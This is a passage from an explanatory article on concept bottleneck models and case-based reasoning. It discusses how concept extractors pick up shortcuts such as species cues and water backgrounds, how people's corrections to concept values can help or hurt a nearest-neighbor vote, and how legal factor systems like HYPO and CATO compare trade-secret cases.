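| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic concept model | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score, and a probabilistic one also estimates its uncertainty. In the bird images, the choice of which part to cover made almost no difference to any of the models. In one example, the predicted tail color stayed the same with the tail hidden, presumably because the extractor inferred it from the head or body. The standard model did somewhat better on COCO, where one object is a less reliable clue to another.

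Raman and colleagues also tested extractors on artificial images in which each shape was independent of the others, so there were no shortcuts to learn. Covering the relevant shape changed the standard model's scores by 0.5 on average, compared with 0.05 for covering an unrelated shape. This suggests that correlations in the data cause much of the problem with bird images. But even on the artificial images, where the deepest extractors were 100% accurate on concepts, the researchers could move a concept's score by more than 0.9 by deliberately altering only pixels outside its region. Such changes are unlikely to occur by accident, but they show that an extractor with perfect accuracy can still be affected by the rest of the image.

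### Species cues and bird heads

Class-level labels encourage these shortcuts. If every photograph of a species has the same concept values, an extractor can do well by recognizing the species and reporting its typical concepts. Standard models match the birds' majority-vote labels about 95% of the time, while the per-image annotations match those labels only about 82% of the time. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* argues that an extractor can score this high only by using cues to the species. Annotation mistakes explain part of the gap, but very high concept accuracy on this dataset is still a reason to suspect that the extractor is relying on species cues.

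The audit also tested extractors that compute each concept from one small image patch. It then trained a linear classifier on the concept scores to measure how much they revealed about the species.

| Largest area a score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
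| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the information in the scores about the species therefore seems to come from outside any small patch. Some of this is legitimate, since a patch of 9 × 9 pixels is too small to show the shape of a wing. The networks also differed in other ways, so patch size may not explain the whole drop.

Small patches don't guarantee that the extractor uses the right part either. With 33-pixel patches and class-level labels, the strongest patch for a head concept was near the head 80% of the time, but the strongest patch for a body concept was near the body only 18% of the time. Blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.755 for head concepts and 0.135 for others, on a scale from −1 to 1. A bird's head is a strong clue to its species, so the extractor learned to use it for wing and tail concepts too. Training on per-image annotations raised the rate for body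 concepts from 18% to 46% but lowered the rate for head concepts from 80% to 59%. For tail and leg concepts, the strongest patch was still near the right part only 8% and 4% of the time.

The audit also ran the blurring test on a concept embedding model. Blurring the relevant part lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered it by about half as much. The species prediction changed in 19.4% of these tests, because this model's final step also uses the unnamed numbers. If a neighbor vote used only this model's concept scores, hiding a bird's wing would hardly affect the "wing" term of the distance.

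### Extractors that agree with one another

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, report more encouraging results. They trained five concept models separately on the birds, then combined the extractor from one with the final step from another. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, whereas the exchanged parts would not have worked together if each extractor had put its own private code into the scores. The extractors' yes-or-no outputs also matched 95.7% of the time.

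The same test can also detect serious problems. On artificial images of colored shapes, the researchers reduced the weight on concept errors during joint training. The original models still predicted the label almost perfectly, but accuracy fell to chance when the researchers swapped parts between models. Agreement with the true concepts also fell to chance.

The bird result shows that the scores have a stable meaning, but that meaning may not match their names. Five extractors trained on photographs in which webbed feet always occur with water could all learn to detect water instead of feet, and they would still be interchangeable. For a neighbor vote, the equivalent test would use one extractor for the query and another for the stored cases. It would detect whether an extractor encodes concepts in a way the other doesn't share, but it would miss an error that both had learned from the same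 correlation.

### Testing one concept at a time

The argument about opacity applies mainly to concepts that a model predicts, including a language model's yes/no answers about texts. CogCBR, by contrast, computes walking speed from pressure sensors with a stated formula, and people enter the values in a loan file. A sensor can fail and an applicant can lie, but we know what the number is supposed to measure and how to check it. Annotators can make mistakes too, but we can ask them what they saw. NN-kNN's network features are at the other extreme, because they have no names to check.

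Even when a concept is predicted, its name makes it possible to design a test. Someone who suspects that the webbed-feet extractor is really detecting water can try it on photos of ducks on land and herons in water. If they are right, it will get every one wrong. Nobody could design such a test for coordinate 417 of an embedding, because nobody has said what that coordinate should measure. We can learn a great deal about what an extractor responds to from its accuracy on images chosen to separate a concept from what usually appears with it, but not from its accuracy on ordinary test images.

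Koh and colleagues built a dataset of this kind. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, using one type of place for each species. For example, every robin in the training images might appear against the sky. They then reassigned the places for the test images, so robins might appear on grassy plains. An ordinary network got 63% of the species wrong, while concept models got 48% to 50% wrong. The concept models' extractors got about 7% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% on the original photographs.

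Koh and colleagues explain that each concept occurs in several species, and so against several backgrounds in training, which makes the background a poor clue to the concept. This advantage of predicting concepts depends on the concept. If nearly all birds with webbed feet live on water, the background remains a good clue to webbed feet no matter how many species have them. A 7% error rate across 112 concepts also still means about eight errors per bird.

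Targeted tests find only the shortcuts that somebody thinks of, and collecting unusual photographs for hundreds of concepts would take a lot of work. Covering or blurring the relevant part is easier because the tester doesn't have to guess the shortcut, but someone must know where the part is. These tests are most useful for the concepts with the largest weights, since errors there can change the neighbors most.

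### Correcting a concept

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. On the knee X-rays, where grades run from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the root mean square error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting bird concepts also improved accuracy, but a large gain required correcting several groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colors. The bird result is optimistic because it assumes that every bird of a species has the same concept values.

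The benefit depended on how the model had learned to use its scores. The independently trained model was slightly less accurate before any corrections but the most accurate once all ten X-ray concepts were set to their true values. Supplying the true concepts made predictions slightly worse in a joint model that gave concept errors very little weight. According to the audit, this happens because a correction has the intended effect only if the score means what the person thinks it means. If a model has learned to treat its "curved beak" score as evidence of a species, correcting the score to match the beak gives the model the wrong information.

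These models all had a trained final step. A plain neighbor vote doesn't learn what a score means, but the stored values can cause a similar problem. In the mallard example, correcting "webbed feet" from no to yes fixes the label. The query's distance to the mallard on the pond falls from 2 to 0, and its distance to the pheasant in the field rises from 1 to 3.

Suppose memory instead holds a mallard on a lawn and a pheasant beside a pond, and their concept values also come from the water-detecting extractor. The table shows the effect of the same correction on all four distances.

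| Stored bird | Extractor's value for "webbed feet" | Distance before correction | Distance after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallard on a pond | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Pheasant in a field | No | 1 | 3 |
| Mallard on a lawn | No | 0 | 2 |
| Pheasant beside a pond | Yes | 3 | 1 |

With only the last two birds in memory, the correction changes the classifier's answer from right to wrong. The query and the stored mallard had the same error, which canceled out until someone corrected the query. If memory held human annotations, both mallards would have webbed feet and neither pheasant would, so the correction would help in either case. A system that accepts corrections should therefore store annotations, or at least let users correct the neighbors as well as the query.

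Correcting one query also leaves the extractor unchanged, so the next mallard on a lawn will get the same wrong value. Naming the coordinates does make repeated errors easier to find. If users keep changing "webbed feet" from no to yes for birds on land, a designer knows which part of the extractor to retrain.

### Corrections without named coordinates

Correcting a concept doesn't require a distance over named concepts. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a way to correct an ordinary network:

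1. Train a probe, which is a small model that predicts the concepts from the network's embedding. This needs only a small set of images with concept labels.
2. When a user supplies corrected concepts $c'$, look for a new embedding $z'$ that stays close to the original embedding $z$ but makes the probe predict $c'$.
3. Pass $z'$ through the rest of the network to get a new label.

The second step minimizes

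$$\lambda L_C\big(q(z'),c'\big)+d(z,z')$$

where $q$ is the probe, $L_C$ penalizes differences from the corrected concepts, $d$ is the distance between the embeddings, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the probe's predictions must match $c'$. Laguna and colleagues measure the benefit as the average drop in label loss after a correction. They also fine-tuned networks to make this drop larger. On chest X-rays, the fine-tuned networks benefited more from corrections than concept bottleneck models did.

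A neighbor vote on embeddings could use the first two steps and then search for the stored cases nearest to $z'$, although the paper doesn't test this. This weakens the argument that named coordinates are better because they allow corrections. But people still couldn't interpret the distances between embeddings, and the probe could have learned to detect water instead of webbed feet.

### Whether people notice the errors

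Studies that measure the gains from correcting concept values usually assume that someone already knows the right ones. In Koh and colleagues' tests, the right values came from the dataset. Koh and colleagues think a radiologist working with a concept model might do better than either alone, but say that careful studies with people are needed to show this. In Huy and colleagues' test of CSR, a medical student chose the corrections, but only for borderline cases. Neither experiment used a neighbor vote.

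The water example suggests that people would miss many errors. The extractor's answer looks right for every duck on a pond, so users would notice the error only when a duck stands on land and they check its feet. Showing the evidence for each concept would help, as CSR does by displaying the matching patch. If the patch for "webbed feet" contains only ripples, a user can spot the problem even though the answer is right. A useful experiment would show people a query, its neighbors and each concept's contribution, with and without the patches, and count how many wrong values or irrelevant patches they notice.

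### Comparing legal cases by factors

Lawyers have long compared cases in named respects, so law shows what happens when people supply the concept values. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* describes two influential programs for trade secret disputes, in which a plaintiff claims that a defendant misused confidential information.

HYPO, from the 1980s, compares 33 cases on 13 dimensions, such as how many outsiders the plaintiff told and how strong the plaintiff's security was. It ranks one precedent above another only if the first shares with the current case every dimension that the second shares, and at least one more. In one dispute, *Space Aero* shared three dimensions with the current case and *Automated Systems* shared two. Neither ranked higher, because the two dimensions *Automated Systems* shared weren't both among *Space Aero*'s three. HYPO doesn't add up differences, so it doesn't have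 to decide how much a bribe counts relative to a security measure, but its rule leaves many precedents unranked.

Bench-Capon considers a nearest-neighbor method but argues against it because lawyers don't reason that way and because statistical methods would have needed hundreds or thousands of analyzed cases.

HYPO's successor, CATO, helped teach law students how to argue that a precedent doesn't apply. It describes 148 cases with 26 factors, each present or absent. Every factor favors one side, and *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) counts 13 for each side. The following invented example shows why the side a factor favors matters when cases differ.

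| | Nondisclosure agreement (favors plaintiff) | Security measures (favors plaintiff) | Reverse-engineerable (favors defendant) | Disclosed in negotiations (favors defendant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent, won by the plaintiff | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| New case 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New case 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Both new cases differ from the precedent on one factor, so with equal weights they are equally far from it. But in case 1 the difference helps the plaintiff, who can argue that someone with a stronger case than the earlier winner should also win. In case 2 it helps the defendant, who can argue that the precedent doesn't apply. CATO teaches students to look only for the second type of difference. An inspectable distance could also count only that type, by giving zero weight to any difference that strengthens the side that won the precedent.

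An analyst, not the program, reads the facts of each case and decides which factors are present. Bench-Capon notes that this also means deciding where a matter of degree stops favoring one side. For example, the analyst must decide how many outsiders a plaintiff can tell before the disclosures count for the defendant. This judgment comes before the comparison, much as an extractor's output does, but the analyst works from written definitions and can defend each choice. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) gives each factor's meaning and a legal rationale for it. The rationale for "disclosed in negotiations" is that the plaintiff gave the property away.

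### Factors assigned by machine

Kevin Ashley, who had developed HYPO with Edwina Rissland, and Stefanie Brüninghaus later automated the analyst's work with two programs. SMILE assigned the factors from a short summary of the facts, and IBP used the factors and past cases to predict who would win. IBP predicted outcomes well when people had assigned the factors, but SMILE assigned them much less reliably, and the combined system had only some success at predicting outcomes from text. Of the learning methods they compared for reading the summaries, a nearest-neighbor algorithm gave the best results, so the comparison by legal factors depended on a comparison between pieces of text.

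Language models now seem much better at this task, at least on simple texts. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, had one model write short passages about trade-secret disputes. A second model checked each passage against all 26 factor definitions, and a third settled disagreements. People who checked 220 of the resulting passages without seeing the models' labels agreed with those labels on 217 (98.6%).

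The passages were much easier than real cases, however. Each was two to four sentences long and usually expressed a single factor. Zhang and Ashley kept a passage only if the checks confirmed that it expressed the intended factor. The study didn't test any real judgments, which are long, combine several factors and report facts that the parties dispute.

The passages also don't show whether a model is responding to the legal facts or to familiar wording. A simple classifier that used only single words and word pairs separated passages with a given factor from the others almost perfectly. Zhang and Ashley also looked for the factors inside three smaller language models, using features that sparse autoencoders had found in the embeddings. In one model, the same feature was the best single predictor of two factors, "the information could be reverse-engineered" and "the defendant actually reverse-engineered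 it". The law treats these differently, since something can be possible without anyone having done it. If that feature alone determined both coordinates, a distance could count two cases as alike in what the defendant did when they were alike only in what was possible. Combining several features predicted each factor better, so the models contain more information than this one feature provides.

Zhang and Ashley propose testing with passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording similar, such as one in which someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures. Such a passage would test a legal factor the way a photograph of a duck on land tests "webbed feet".
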